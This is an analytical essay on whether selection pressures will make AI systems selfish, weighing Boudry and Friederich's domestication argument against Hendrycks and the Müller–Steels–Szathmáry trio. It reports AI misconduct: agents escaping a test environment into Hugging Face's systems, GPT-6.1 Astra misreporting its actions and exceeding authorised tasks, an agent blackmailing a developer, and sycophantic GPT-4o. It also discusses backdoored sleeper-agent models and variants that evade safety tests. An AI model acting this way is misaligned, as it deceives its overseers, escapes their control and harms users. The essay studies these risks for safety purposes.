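AI is marginal on only some dimensions. A model's stored parameters are separate from its running copies, much as an animal's egg cells are separate from the rest of its body. But copying works quite differently. DNA copying gets about one letter in 100,000 wrong before repair. After repair, at most about one letter in 10 billion is wrong each time an animal or plant cell copies its DNA. Computers can copy a file without any errors, so a population of models that relied on copying mistakes for variation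 would hardly evolve. Boudry and Friederich object that Hendrycks never specifies where else the variation in AI would come from.

A population far from the paradigm cases can still be dangerous. Large changes and tangled descent interfere with slow accumulation of small improvements, but a company could produce a dangerous system in one large change. Boudry and Friederich agree that direction matters most for the dispute about selfishness. They distinguish direction in variation from direction in selection and consider selection more important. For example, a breeder who always picks the gentlest animals will end up with gentle animals even if every mutation is random.

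An AI could also direct selection. Boudry and Friederich expect that a highly intelligent AI would plan its own successors, so its evolution would not be blind. They take this as a reason to think natural selection is losing importance. But an AI that chose successors to suit its own aims could be as dangerous as one that evolved blindly. Dog breeding is safe for people because people control it, so a case for AI safety must show who directs selection as well as that selection has foresight.

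### The charge of equivocation

Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of a "semantic shift" in his use of "natural selection". He claims that natural selection acts on AI, using the term in a minimal sense that covers any process that meets Lewontin's conditions. But his evidence that natural selection tends to produce selfish traits comes from wild animals, which evolved by blind selection. The claim about selfishness is unreliable if the term keeps its minimal sense, because breeding also meets Lewontin's conditions and often produces the opposite of selfishness. Hendrycks could restrict the term to blind selection, but he hasn't shown that blind selection acts on AI, because a process can meet Lewontin's conditions whether or not anyone is choosing.

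Hendrycks discusses the difference between natural and artificial selection in an appendix but sets it aside because it has little theoretical importance in biology. He also writes there that Lewontin's conditions establish that natural selection would distort the AI population in a way "antithetical to humans". Boudry and Friederich reply that the difference between natural and artificial selection greatly affects which traits are favored, though it doesn't affect whether selection occurs.

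Blind selection favors selfishness because an animal that stays alive and gathers resources will, in almost any environment, leave more offspring or help more of its relatives reproduce. There are well-understood exceptions, such as bees that die defending the hive. Under domestication, however, an animal's reproduction depends on the breeder's approval, which it may lose by fighting for food or resisting handling.

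The equivocation charge is sound, but it doesn't refute Hendrycks's conclusion. He also argues that competition pushes companies to choose ruthless systems or to stop making the choice themselves, which could still support his conclusion. Boudry and Friederich answer this argument separately, by comparing AI with other risky technologies. The equivocation charge does mean that Hendrycks needs evidence about what people will choose under pressure, which the definition of natural selection can't provide.

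### Breeding for tameness

Dogs are the main example in *The Selfish Machine*. Breeders have made many breeds meek, obedient and slow to attack. Dog breeding meets Lewontin's conditions, since dogs differ in temperament, puppies take after their parents, and temperament affects which dogs breed. Owners often kill dogs that attack people, or at least keep them from having puppies.

Strong selection can make a population safer when people choose which trait to select for. Suppose a breeder gives ten dogs aggression scores of 1 through 10, which average 5.5, and breeds only the seven calmest, which average 4. If puppies inherit half of their parents' difference from the original average, the next generation will average 4.75. In the Price equation, the selection term is −1.5 and the transmission term is +0.75, because the puppies fall partway back toward the old average. If the breeder selects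 more strictly and uses only the three calmest dogs, the selection term is −3.5 and the puppies average 3.75.

Whether domestication makes AI systems safe depends on the breeder. People have bred dogs to fight, and Boudry and Friederich mention the American Bully XL as a breed that can be dangerous even to its owners. An army that repeatedly selected the most lethal of its AI weapons would be domesticating them in the same sense. Boudry and Friederich therefore warn against treating "domesticated" as a synonym for "safe".

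By their standard, which is control over reproduction, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most of them choose their own mates. Not all biologists accept this standard. In *A universally applicable definition for domestication*, Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025) reject the common view of domestication as a human achievement and write that domestic species came from a wider range of relationships than human control. This does not affect the logic of the objection, which needs only one clear case of breeding against aggression. But it makes history less reassuring, because some species may have become domestic without anyone controlling which animals bred.

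Boudry and Friederich observed in 2024 that GPT-4 was not producing GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making varied copies of itself. People at OpenAI decided what to build and what to release. AI systems now do a substantial part of designing new ones, but this affects variation more than selection. A company can let an AI write most of the code for its next model and still decide for itself whether to release that model.

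### Breeder and ecosystem scenarios

In an April 2026 PNAS paper warning about evolvable AI, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish two scenarios. In the breeder scenario, humans set the criteria for reproduction. In the ecosystem scenario, systems reproduce in an open environment and the criteria emerge from competition. This is close to Boudry and Friederich's distinction between domestication and going feral.

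One example of an ecosystem is Tierra, a simulated world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time without anyone scoring them. Parasites appeared that exploited other programs, and further parasites then exploited those parasites. Tierra's selection criteria emerged from this competition, but the programs stayed safely inside a closed environment.

Both sides agree that an ecosystem of advanced AI systems would be dangerous, but they disagree about how much protection the breeder scenario offers and how long it will last. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry quotes and answers several of the trio's objections. He later condensed the essay into a letter to PNAS, *Domesticated, not feral*, and the trio replied to it in July 2026.

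### Many breeders

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry first object that Boudry and Friederich assume central control. Some companies publish the parameters of their models, known as open weights, so that anyone can run and modify them. Hobbyists, customers and competitors then all influence which versions spread. The critics consider this closer to ecology than to animal breeding.

Boudry answers that people still do the selecting when there are many breeders. Thousands of people shaped medieval crops and dogs without any central program. He adds that a variety of breeders makes it less likely that all AI systems will converge on a single selfish type, just as dog breeds have developed in many directions.

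He is right that open weights do not by themselves produce blind selection. His point about variety also counts against Hendrycks's prediction that AI systems in general, or at least the influential ones, will become selfish. It is a weaker argument for safety. Suppose 100 groups adapt the same open model, and 95 of them select for caution while five select for willingness to break rules. The average model may become more cautious, but five lines become more dangerous with every round. If anyone can copy the most dangerous version, the average is a poor measure of the risk.

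Breeders with different goals still share some selection pressures. Greyhound and poodle breeders want different dogs, but neither can breed from a dog that dies young. Similarly, people with very different uses for an open model all tend to pass on versions that are cheap to run and easy to copy. These traits make it easier for a model to spread after someone has made it harmful, though they aren't selfish in themselves.

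Control over reproduction also includes the power to stop it. A medieval farmer could kill a vicious dog, but a company can't recall a parameter file that thousands of people have downloaded. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* (HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, 2026) reports that the trio want central human control over AI reproduction to be "absolute and complete". No one has that control over open-weight models. Boudry's answer is therefore right about what blind selection is, but it does not show that the many breeders could undo a mistake made by one of them.

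### Breeding by later users

A company may select for obedience, but later users may select for something else. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry mention platforms that favor engagement or the ability to get past filters, and attackers who favor offensive skill. They argue that such selection can bring back selfish traits that the original developer removed.

Boudry accepts that later users may do this and that it may cause harm. But he attributes the harm to the people who choose the traits, comparing them to tobacco companies, which designed cigarettes to be as addictive as possible without blind evolution. He also objects to calling the resulting systems selfish. The trio ask who was controlling whom when people bred cannabis for a stronger drug effect. Boudry thinks this is like claiming that poodle genes manipulate people into liking fluffy dogs. The description isn't strictly false, but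 human tastes are enough to explain why poodles are fluffy.

Boudry is right about the terminology. If attackers breed a model to break into computers, the attackers' aims explain the result without reference to the model's interests. But someone worried about AI risk has little reason to care whether the harm counts as Darwinian. The two sides hardly disagree on the practical point, since *The Selfish Machine* already includes the warning about fighting dogs.

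Boudry's answer also neglects unintended changes. Charles Darwin distinguished methodical selection, in which breeders aim at a particular result, from unconscious selection, in which they simply favor certain animals and the breed changes as a result. Suppose a platform keeps whichever version of a chatbot holds people's attention longest, and those versions turn out to flatter and mislead. The platform would have selected for manipulation without intending to. Boudry counts such cases as domestication, and he notes that many historical breeders selected unconsciously. But domestication is reassuring mainly because breeders get the traits they want, so it is less reassuring when more of the selection is unconscious.

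### Breeding for intelligence

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's main objection is that developers select AI for cognitive ability, and people control other species largely because humans are more intelligent. Farmers have mostly bred for traits such as the taste of milk or the size of corn, which don't affect whether people can control the organism. The three conclude that selecting for ability could gradually remove the basis of human control.

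Suppose a laboratory has four candidate models with benchmark scores of 50, 60, 70 and 80. In tests, operators manage to overrule them in 99, 98, 96 and 93 percent of cases, an average of 96.5 percent. The laboratory keeps the two models with the highest scores, for which the average is 94.5 percent. Resistance increased, although no one selected for it, because it was correlated with ability. If the rates had instead been 96, 97, 97 and 96 percent, the same choice would have left the average unchanged.

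A laboratory that measured both capability and controllability could instead keep the two most controllable models. Their average benchmark score would be 55, compared with 75 for the two most capable. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) describes this kind of conflict as a trade-off between utility and controllability that makes breeding riskier. Whether the two traits conflict in AI is an empirical question. Boudry cites a post by Will Rinehart, who argues that newer models have scored better on tests of alignment, which measure whether models behave as people intend. Dogs also show that breeders can select for controllability directly, so the account of animal breeding in *Reply to Boudry* leaves out the most relevant example.

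Boudry's main answer uses the example of chess computers. Programmers have selected them for strength for decades, and they now play far better than any grandmaster, yet they are no harder to control. He concludes that a desire for dominance doesn't come automatically with cognitive ability. In his view, someone has to program it, or it must arise through thousands of generations of blind selection.

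Chess computers are good evidence that a system can become extremely good at a task without acquiring a wish to dominate, but they are poor evidence about control. A chess program can only choose moves. A stronger one chooses better moves, but it still has no information about its operators or the computer it runs on. In the example of the four models, every chess program would have an overrule rate of 100 percent whatever its benchmark score, so selecting for strength could not reduce control.

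The skills that make a general-purpose agent useful are also the skills it would need to get around restrictions. Repairing software requires reading unfamiliar code, finding flaws in it and running commands, and negotiating with suppliers requires modeling what people know and want. Selecting for these skills makes agents more capable of evading control, even if they have no inclination to do so.

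The inclination could also come from sources that Boudry leaves out. In Mallen and Shlegeris's behavioral selection model, training can strengthen a motive that no one programmed, as long as the motive leads to rewarded behavior. This doesn't require thousands of generations or competition in the wild.

A reader commenting on Boudry's later essay raised a case from July 2026, in which OpenAI agents broke out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, concluded after investigating that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored, a narrow aim more like a chess program's than a wild animal's. Developers had built and trained these agents under full domestication, and the agents still attacked an outside company. The case supports Boudry's view that capable systems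 need not seek dominance, but the chess comparison is the weakest of his four answers, because the case also shows that systems can escape control without seeking dominance.

### Judging a system by its behavior

Müller and colleagues' fourth objection is that breeders of complex AI can judge it only by its phenotype, meaning its observable traits. Developers can see what a model does but cannot fully understand why. They argue that this makes it hard to test for rare but catastrophic failures.

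Boudry replies that this was true of all breeding until recently. For thousands of years, people bred dogs for their looks and behavior without knowing anything about genes. *The Selfish Machine* had conceded that AI development might return to this older kind of engineering, in which people work by trial and error on things they don't understand.

The historical comparison is accurate, and breeders can select for tameness without understanding its causes. But such selection works only for traits that show up often enough to notice. Suppose a model fails catastrophically in one task out of every 100,000. A developer who tests it on 10,000 tasks has about a 90 percent chance of seeing no such failure. If users then give it 10 million tasks a day, it will fail about 100 times a day. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure in advance, the developer would need about 300,000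 test tasks that resemble real use.

Dog breeders face the same problem on a smaller scale. A dog that bites very rarely may pass for gentle and be bred, but it bites one person at a time and other dogs don't share its exact flaws, whereas all copies of a model have the same flaws. Boudry and Friederich themselves give a less comforting example, in which potato breeders often ended up with poisonous varieties because a dormant gene became active again. Developers have some advantages over those breeders. They can retrain a faulty model, and research on the inner workings of models may eventually let them examine more than behavior. Until then, the objection holds for rare failures, but it has little force against selection for traits that appear every day.

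### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The two sides also disagree about how to classify a real system, the Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber that would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove that the change was an improvement. Because such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes, the Darwin Gödel Machine tests its changes instead.

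Their system starts with a single coding agent, which consists of a language model and a Python program that lets the model run commands and edit files. The parameters of the language model never change. Only the surrounding program evolves, in a repeated cycle:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. Agents with higher test scores are more likely to be picked, and agents that already have many working offspring are less likely, but every agent in the archive has some chance.
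2. The parent examines records of its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The modified version is its child.
3. The system tests the child, first on ten coding tasks and then, if it does well enough, on larger sets.
4. The child enters the archive if its program runs and it can still edit code. Otherwise the system discards it.

Zhang and colleagues ran 80 iterations, each producing one new agent. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, the share of tasks solved rose from 20.0 to 50.0 percent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The agents had given themselves more precise editing tools and had begun trying several solutions to a problem and picking the best one. The improvements also carried over to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model not used in the run. With that model, the original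 program solved 19.0 percent of a SWE-bench sample and the evolved program solved 59.5 percent.

Two comparisons show where the gains came from. In one, the original agent wrote all the modifications, so improved agents could not use their improvements to make better offspring, and progress soon slowed. In the other, the system kept only its latest working version, and a bad change made later improvement harder. The archive of earlier versions mattered because the line that led to the best SWE-bench agent got worse twice along the way, and anyone who kept only the top scorer would have lost it.

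Müller, Steels and Szathmáry describe systems like this as "edging closer" to the ecosystem scenario. The search is open-ended, and the agents get better at improving themselves. Boudry classifies this as breeding, because humans chose the benchmarks that largely determine which agents reproduce. None of the agents copy themselves outside the experiment.

Boudry is correct by the trio's own definition, because people set the criteria for fitness, and Zhang and colleagues did not allow the system to modify its rules for choosing parents or maintaining the archive. Those rules also disadvantage lines with many offspring, which would count as successful in an ecosystem. But Boudry's description makes the human role sound more active than it was. No person picked the parents or judged the children during the run. The researchers wrote the rules at the beginning, watched the results and could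 have stopped the process.

This kind of breeding can miss traits that the selection rule doesn't measure. Zhang and colleagues warn that if the benchmarks leave out safety, repeated self-modification could amplify unwanted behavior. They ran the agents in isolated environments with time limits and found no evidence of harmful behavior. That result is reasonable for 80 coding agents built around an unchanging model, but it provides little information about systems that retrain their own parameters.

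Later systems have changed more of the process. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search with a measure of how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes systems called Hyperagents that can also edit the procedure by which they modify themselves. As long as people set the final test, both changes are still closer to breeding than to evolution in an ecosystem. However, that test and the power to stop the run become the main things that keep the process under human control.

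### Precaution and thresholds

The disagreement about classification matters because Müller and colleagues want governments to act before an ecosystem forms. They appeal to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm. They argue that when the possible outcomes include the collapse of society, policy should address the worst of them.

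Boudry objects that the principle ignores the cost of giving up a technology. For example, he blames opposition to Golden Rice, a crop engineered to prevent vitamin A deficiency, for tens of thousands of cases of stunted growth and blindness. Yet he accepts that catastrophic and irreversible risks may need a stricter rule, and he supports the trio's proposal to ban the release of self-replicating AI agents. In practice, he and the trio therefore disagree mainly about how strictly to regulate AI that people still breed.

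Any such regulation would need a way to tell the two scenarios apart. In a further letter to PNAS, *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) call the distinction useful but say it will be difficult to govern with unless it is turned into measurable thresholds. They propose assessing the whole system around a model as well as the model itself. The Darwin Gödel Machine shows why an assessment of the model alone would not be enough. Its language model stayed the same through all 80 iterations, and all of the evolution took place in the code around it.

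## Whether markets and laboratories reward dangerous traits

Control over which AI systems get copied protects people only if those who have it usually reject dangerous ones. Skeptics think they do, because almost everyone has a reason to want well-behaved AI. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry writes that companies, regulators and consumers all push for systems that are obedient, helpful and cooperative, even to the point of being annoyingly timid and flattering. *The Selfish Machine* quotes the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who expects that a learning system will "soon die out" if it fails to do what people want, while systems that serve people even slightly better will multiply.

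Biologists call the relation between traits and fitness in a given environment a fitness landscape, and they picture selection as moving a population uphill, toward higher fitness. Skeptics argue that disobedience and deceit lower an AI system's fitness, so selection would work against them. The covariance between those traits and fitness in the Price equation would then be negative, whereas Hendrycks expects competition to make it positive.

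### Aviation and nuclear power

Boudry and Friederich look for precedents in other risky technologies that developed under economic and national competition. Flying is the clearest success. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that a passenger's risk of dying on a commercial flight fell 39-fold, from about 1 in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to about 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Boudry and Friederich attribute the improvement to better physics and engineering, national and international regulation, and passengers who care a great deal about safety. Airlines that neglect safety can go out of business. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures at the airline, and the legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy.

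Nuclear power is now among the safest energy sources, although early critics predicted that providers racing to build cheap reactors would let safety standards slide. Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson estimated in 2007 that coal power causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity in Europe, mostly through air pollution, compared with about 3 for natural gas and fewer than 0.1 for nuclear power. Boudry and Friederich add that reactors have become safer over the decades, judging by measures such as core damage frequency, the calculated chance that an accident will damage a reactor's core. Some analysts think the safety rules have become excessive.

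Competition can coexist with rising safety, as Hendrycks accepts, but neither nuclear power nor aviation shows that competition produces safety by itself. Boudry and Friederich make their conclusion depend on strict regulation, liability laws and customers who want safety. Nuclear power is also a weak test of market pressure, because state-owned companies and regulated monopolies built many of the reactors. In aviation, the Boeing 737 MAX is a counterexample. Boeing rushed its development to compete with a new Airbus model and misled regulators about flight-control software that contributed to two crashes, which killed 346 people. The correction worked, in that regulators grounded the aircraft, but only after the second crash.

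Boudry and Friederich concede two differences between AI and these technologies. The first is that AI has a wider range of uses. Engineers can list the ways a reactor might fail, such as loss of coolant, and trace the causes and effects of each. Regulators who want to stop the spread of nuclear weapons can watch a few critical steps, such as uranium enrichment. General-purpose AI could do harm in far more ways, from helping someone make a biological weapon to concentrating political power, and nobody has a complete list. Boudry and Friederich accept that this may make AI harder to regulate but see no reason why it would favor selfishness. In their view, more uses mean more testing and more rules, and therefore more selection by people with some foresight. Such selection can act only on traits that at least one test or rule covers.

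The other difference is that engineers understand how a reactor or a wing works but can't read a neural network's behavior from its parameters. Boudry and Friederich respond with the comparison to early plant and animal breeders, which holds for everyday traits but not for rare failures. The opacity of neural networks also makes it harder to learn from accidents. A plane crash is public, and investigators can usually establish its cause. If an AI system gives slightly dishonest advice to a million people, there may be no single event to investigate.

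### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

The best recent example of a laboratory selecting against a dangerous trait is OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to cancel the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. The company had planned to release it in October in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model behaved deceptively more often than its predecessor. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks that users had authorized without checking with them.

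Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the model had otherwise improved, becoming better at complex tasks and less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete. OpenAI gave up a more capable product at an awkward time. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that its rival Anthropic launched a new model on the same day and that OpenAI's annual developer conference was about to begin.

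In Price equation terms, training had moved the trait in the wrong direction, and selection worked against that change. Hendrycks fears the reverse, that builders will try to make safe systems and competition will undo their work.

The case also partly supports the other side. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that anything to do with safety and alignment involves a trade-off, and that it is hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry had warned of a similar trade-off between usefulness and controllability. If the persistence that keeps an agent from being lazy also leads it to exceed its authority, customers who reward finished work will indirectly reward overreach, even though none of them wants it.

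OpenAI also rejected one version of the model without abandoning the model line. It plans to investigate the cause of the problem and give the underlying model more reinforcement learning, which might remove all of the deception or only what the tests can detect. The political setting may also have influenced the decision. Two months earlier, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop the company from deploying new models without outside safety checks, and a Senate subcommittee had scheduled a hearing on rogue AI for that week. Boudry counts regulators among the forces that favor obedient AI, so this fits his account, but it makes the decision weaker evidence of what a laboratory would do without outside scrutiny.

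### Training models to win an audience

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested whether competition for approval makes language models less honest in sales pitches, election campaigns and social media posts. The title alludes to an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, in which the god Moloch stands for competition that leaves everyone worse off.

1. A model received a real product description, a candidate's biography or a news article, and wrote two messages based on it.
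2. Twenty simulated people read both messages, commented on them and chose one. A separate language model, GPT-4o-mini, played all twenty, with a different biography for each.
3. El and Zou trained the model further on the message that most of the audience preferred and discarded the other. In a second version of the method, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

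Each task had 1,024 examples for training and another 1,024 for testing. After training, each model competed against its original version, and GPT-4o checked both models' messages for harmful content. The table gives the results for text feedback. False claims are misrepresentations of the product in the sales task and disinformation in the other two.

| Task and model | Trained model's win rate (%) | Messages with false claims, before (%) | After (%) |
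|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5 | 0.91 | 1.27 |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0 | 5.70 | 7.23 |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5 | 1.66 | 4.79 |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4 | 7.78 | 5.53 |

The false claims were often small. One trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone. Another wrote that a bombing had killed 80 people when the figure in the article was at least 78. El and Zou also measured populist rhetoric in the campaign statements and encouragement of harmful behavior in the posts. Across both training methods, harmful content increased in 18 of 20 comparisons, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. The two exceptions were for disinformation in Llama's social media posts, which decreased with both methods.

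El and Zou's abstract pairs a 6.3 percent increase in sales with a 14.0 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training runs. The run with the 6.3-point gain had a 5.7 percent rise in deception. The percentages are also relative to low baseline rates, so the 14 percent rise means about three more misleading pitches per thousand.

The result also depends on who is choosing. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described by age, education, income and similar facts instead of biographies. The trained models' gains were mostly larger than with biographies, but the average change in election disinformation was about zero, and encouragement of harmful behavior fell by 5.7 percent on average. Misrepresentation in sales still rose by 18 percent and populism by 19 percent. If deception were the main way to win, it should have increased more when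 the gains were larger.

The experiment does not show whether false claims won the audience over. The trained models may have learned to write in a more specific and vivid style, with invented details as a side effect. Settling this would require testing whether the audience preferred true or false messages from the same model. That comparison would estimate the covariance between deception and success, which is the subject of the skeptics' objection.

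In a test with human participants, people chose the trained model's sales pitches over the original model's in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2 percent, close to the simulated result. But these participants, like the simulated ones, only compared descriptions. They did not buy the product and find out what it was made of. El and Zou accept that real users might know enough to punish fabrication, and American law prohibits deceptive sales practices. When El and Zou tried to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, the service rejected the election task but had no comparable block on sales or social media.

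The experiment shows how selection works when the people choosing cannot check what they read. This describes some markets much better than others. Buyers quickly find out when a coding assistant's program doesn't run, but they may never find out that a news summary was wrong. El and Zou add that AI assistants may soon do much of people's shopping. The buyer would then be a language model, and the simulated customers would represent the market fairly accurately.

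### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

Real users rewarded a bad trait in April 2025. On April 25, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it strikingly sycophantic. The new version praised poor ideas and encouraged users' anger and doubts. OpenAI began restoring the previous version three days later.

OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Users in a trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because the numbers were favorable.

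User approval therefore favored the trait twice, first in training and then in the trial before release. Cowen had expected AIs to evolve to please people and offered this as a reason for optimism, but in this case pleasing people was the defect. OpenAI named mental health and emotional over-reliance among its concerns.

The quick withdrawal supports the skeptics, since the company removed a trait that had scored well on its own metrics. But the correction depended on the flattery being obvious. Users posted absurd examples, and the company could see the problem within a weekend. A model that flattered people only slightly more than its predecessor might have done just as well in the trial without drawing complaints. Selection by ratings would then have continued in the same direction through several updates.

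### Pressure on the laboratories

Competition can also weaken safety without rewarding any particular trait, by making it harder to reject a model. In 2023, Anthropic pledged to pause the development of more capable models if its safeguards fell behind, but it removed this unconditional pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company had eased its restrictions to avoid slowing its development and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

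The reasoning behind such a change is that if one laboratory stops while its rivals continue, customers will use the rivals' models, and the pause may do little to reduce the overall danger. But every laboratory can reason this way. Hendrycks's story of companies dropping their checks one after another requires only that each company would prefer to be careful but would lose too much business by being careful alone.

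The change of policy removes a promise about what Anthropic would do in a situation that may not have arisen yet. It doesn't show that the company now prefers dangerous models or would release one. OpenAI showed in September 2026 that a laboratory under competitive pressure can still stop. Besides canceling GPT-6.1 Astra, it halted training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable systems after an agent got through a gap in its network restrictions. The chief executives of both companies called for slower AI development that month, which suggests that they felt pushed to move faster than they thought wise.

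Will Rinehart, whom Boudry cites on the rising alignment scores of newer models, is more hopeful. He thinks the pressure to release new models also gives companies a strong incentive to build better alignment tools. An agent that ignores instructions is hard to sell, so a company that can make its agents obey has an advantage. How reassuring the scores are depends on how accurately they measure alignment.

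### Selecting for a trait and for its appearance

A selector can act only on what it observes. Regulators who wanted cleaner diesel cars measured exhaust in standard tests, so they selected for clean test results. Volkswagen responded by selling about 11 million cars with software that detected the tests and reduced emissions only during them. AI laboratories face the same problem if a model behaves well in evaluations and differently in use.

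A short calculation shows how good the tests have to be. Suppose that developers test every model and that their tests catch a fraction *d* of the harmful variants, which the developers then delete. Each harmful variant that passes has an advantage *a*, meaning that it leaves 1 + *a* successors for every one that a harmless model leaves. If the tests never reject a harmless model by mistake, the relative fitness of the harmful trait is

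(1 + a)(1 − d)

and the trait spreads when this exceeds 1. Put another way, the tests have to catch more than a/(1 + a) of the harmful variants to make the trait decline.

Suppose a tendency to exaggerate its results wins an AI agent 10 percent more business, so *a* is 0.1. If tests catch 5 percent of such agents, their relative fitness is 1.1 × 0.95, or 1.045, and the trait spreads. Starting from one agent in a hundred, it would reach half the population after about 104 generations. If tests catch 20 percent, the relative fitness is 0.88, and the ratio of exaggerating to honest agents halves every five to six generations. The trait spreads only if tests catch less than about 9 percent of the agents that have it.

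This supports the skeptics' argument, because fairly poor tests are enough to suppress a trait with a small advantage. But to suppress a trait that doubled an agent's success, the tests would have to catch more than half of the agents that had it.

But the formula assumes that all harmful variants are equally easy to catch, and that assumption matters a lot. Suppose a population includes 100 agents that exaggerate blatantly and 10 that do it subtly. Harmless agents leave one successor each, and both kinds of exaggerator have a 10 percent advantage over them. The tests catch 90 percent of the blatant exaggerators but only 2 percent of the subtle ones.

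| Rounds of testing and copying | Blatant | Subtle | All harmful agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 110 |
| 1 | 11 | 10.8 | 21.8 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 11.6 | 12.8 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 12.5 | 12.7 |
| 4 | 0.0 | 13.5 | 13.5 |

After three rounds, the tests have cut the number of harmful agents by almost 90 percent. But nearly all the remaining ones are subtle, and the number of subtle agents grows by about 8 percent a round. The test results also exaggerate the improvement, because the same tests would have caught about 90 agents at the start and would now catch fewer than one. Rising scores on alignment tests are therefore to be expected both when models are becoming safer and when, as here, subtle harmful agents are increasing.

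Müller, Steels and Szathmáry make a similar point in a passage that Boudry quotes. They compare controlling evolving AI to using antibiotics, and argue that any control less than 100 percent effective will select for the ability to get around it. That standard is too strict, because a test that catches enough of every kind of harmful variant will eliminate them all. But they are right that a test that catches some kinds less often than others favors the variants that can get around it. Developers can reduce this problem by using some tests only to check the result, not to select variants.

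The three also claim that hidden triggers already persist under ordinary safety measures, and Boudry objects that they give no reference. *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, describes a relevant experiment. The researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behavior. Training against prompts that provoked it sometimes taught the models to recognize the real trigger more precisely, which made the behavior harder to find. The experiment shows that retraining can hide a trait without removing it, but not that such behavior arises by itself, because the researchers planted it on purpose.

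### Whether current models deceive

Boudry doubts that laboratories have any real deception to select against, since he thinks a deployed model has no stake in whether people believe it. In *What Does AI Want?*, he contrasts such a model with a moth that has deceptive wing markings. The moth doesn't understand the markings, but the genes behind them become more common when the deception works.

Boudry has another explanation for the lies and threats that researchers have recorded. Language models learn from text by people, who often deceive one another, and they are very good at continuing a story. Séb Krier of Google has likewise argued that a model placed in a scenario about a rogue AI will produce text that suits a rogue AI. Boudry writes that a truly Darwinian explanation would require deceptive agents to outcompete honest ones over many generations. He thinks the opposite is happening,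 because laboratories respond to deception by retraining their models and selecting against it in later releases.

Müller and colleagues answer that it matters little whether the deception evolved or emerged from training. Either way, it gives an AI system leverage over people, especially if the system can also act on its own. That leverage could help the system gain further abilities, including copying itself with heritable variation, which could lead to uncontrolled evolution. As an example of leverage, they cite an IEEE Spectrum report about an AI agent that blackmailed a developer.

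The trio have the better argument about the immediate danger. If an agent gives a false account of its work, as GPT-6.1 Astra did in some tests, its operator will be misled whether or not the agent has a stake in the matter. Boudry accepts that the appearance of deception can be worrying enough. But the trio's answer doesn't show that deception spreads because it succeeds, which a Darwinian argument needs.

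The best evidence for that claim comes from training on people's reactions. A deployed model's success at deceiving people can affect what spreads once a company trains its next model on users' reactions to the current one. In El and Zou's experiment, a pitch that won over the audience became training material whether or not it was accurate, and in the GPT-4o episode, users' ratings of one model shaped its replacement. A falsehood that people like can therefore become more common without anyone intending it, much as the moth's markings do. But the loop runs through the company's own training process, so the company can inspect and change it.

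*The Selfish Machine* considers a more calculating kind of deception, in which an AI works out what its developers are selecting for and hides its selfish aims. Boudry and Friederich object that this may be circular, because an AI must already be selfish to have selfish aims to hide. Concealment can't explain where selfishness comes from, but selection only explains how a variant spreads, and in the behavioral selection model the variant can come from training. Their other objection is harder to answer. For the process to be Darwinian, selfishness would have to build up over many generations without developers noticing and acting against it, and Boudry and Friederich know of no good reason to expect this. The table of blatant and subtle agents shows how it could happen, but only if subtle variants exist and developers never improve their tests.

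### Selection for useful AI

The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne use selection pressure for a different purpose in *AI Survival Stories*. They identify four main ways humanity might survive extremely powerful AI over the next few thousand years. Technical barriers might stop AI from becoming that powerful, or humanity might ban the research. If neither happens, the goals of AI systems might keep them from destroying humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable the systems that would. "Destroying" here includes leaving people alive but without control over their future.

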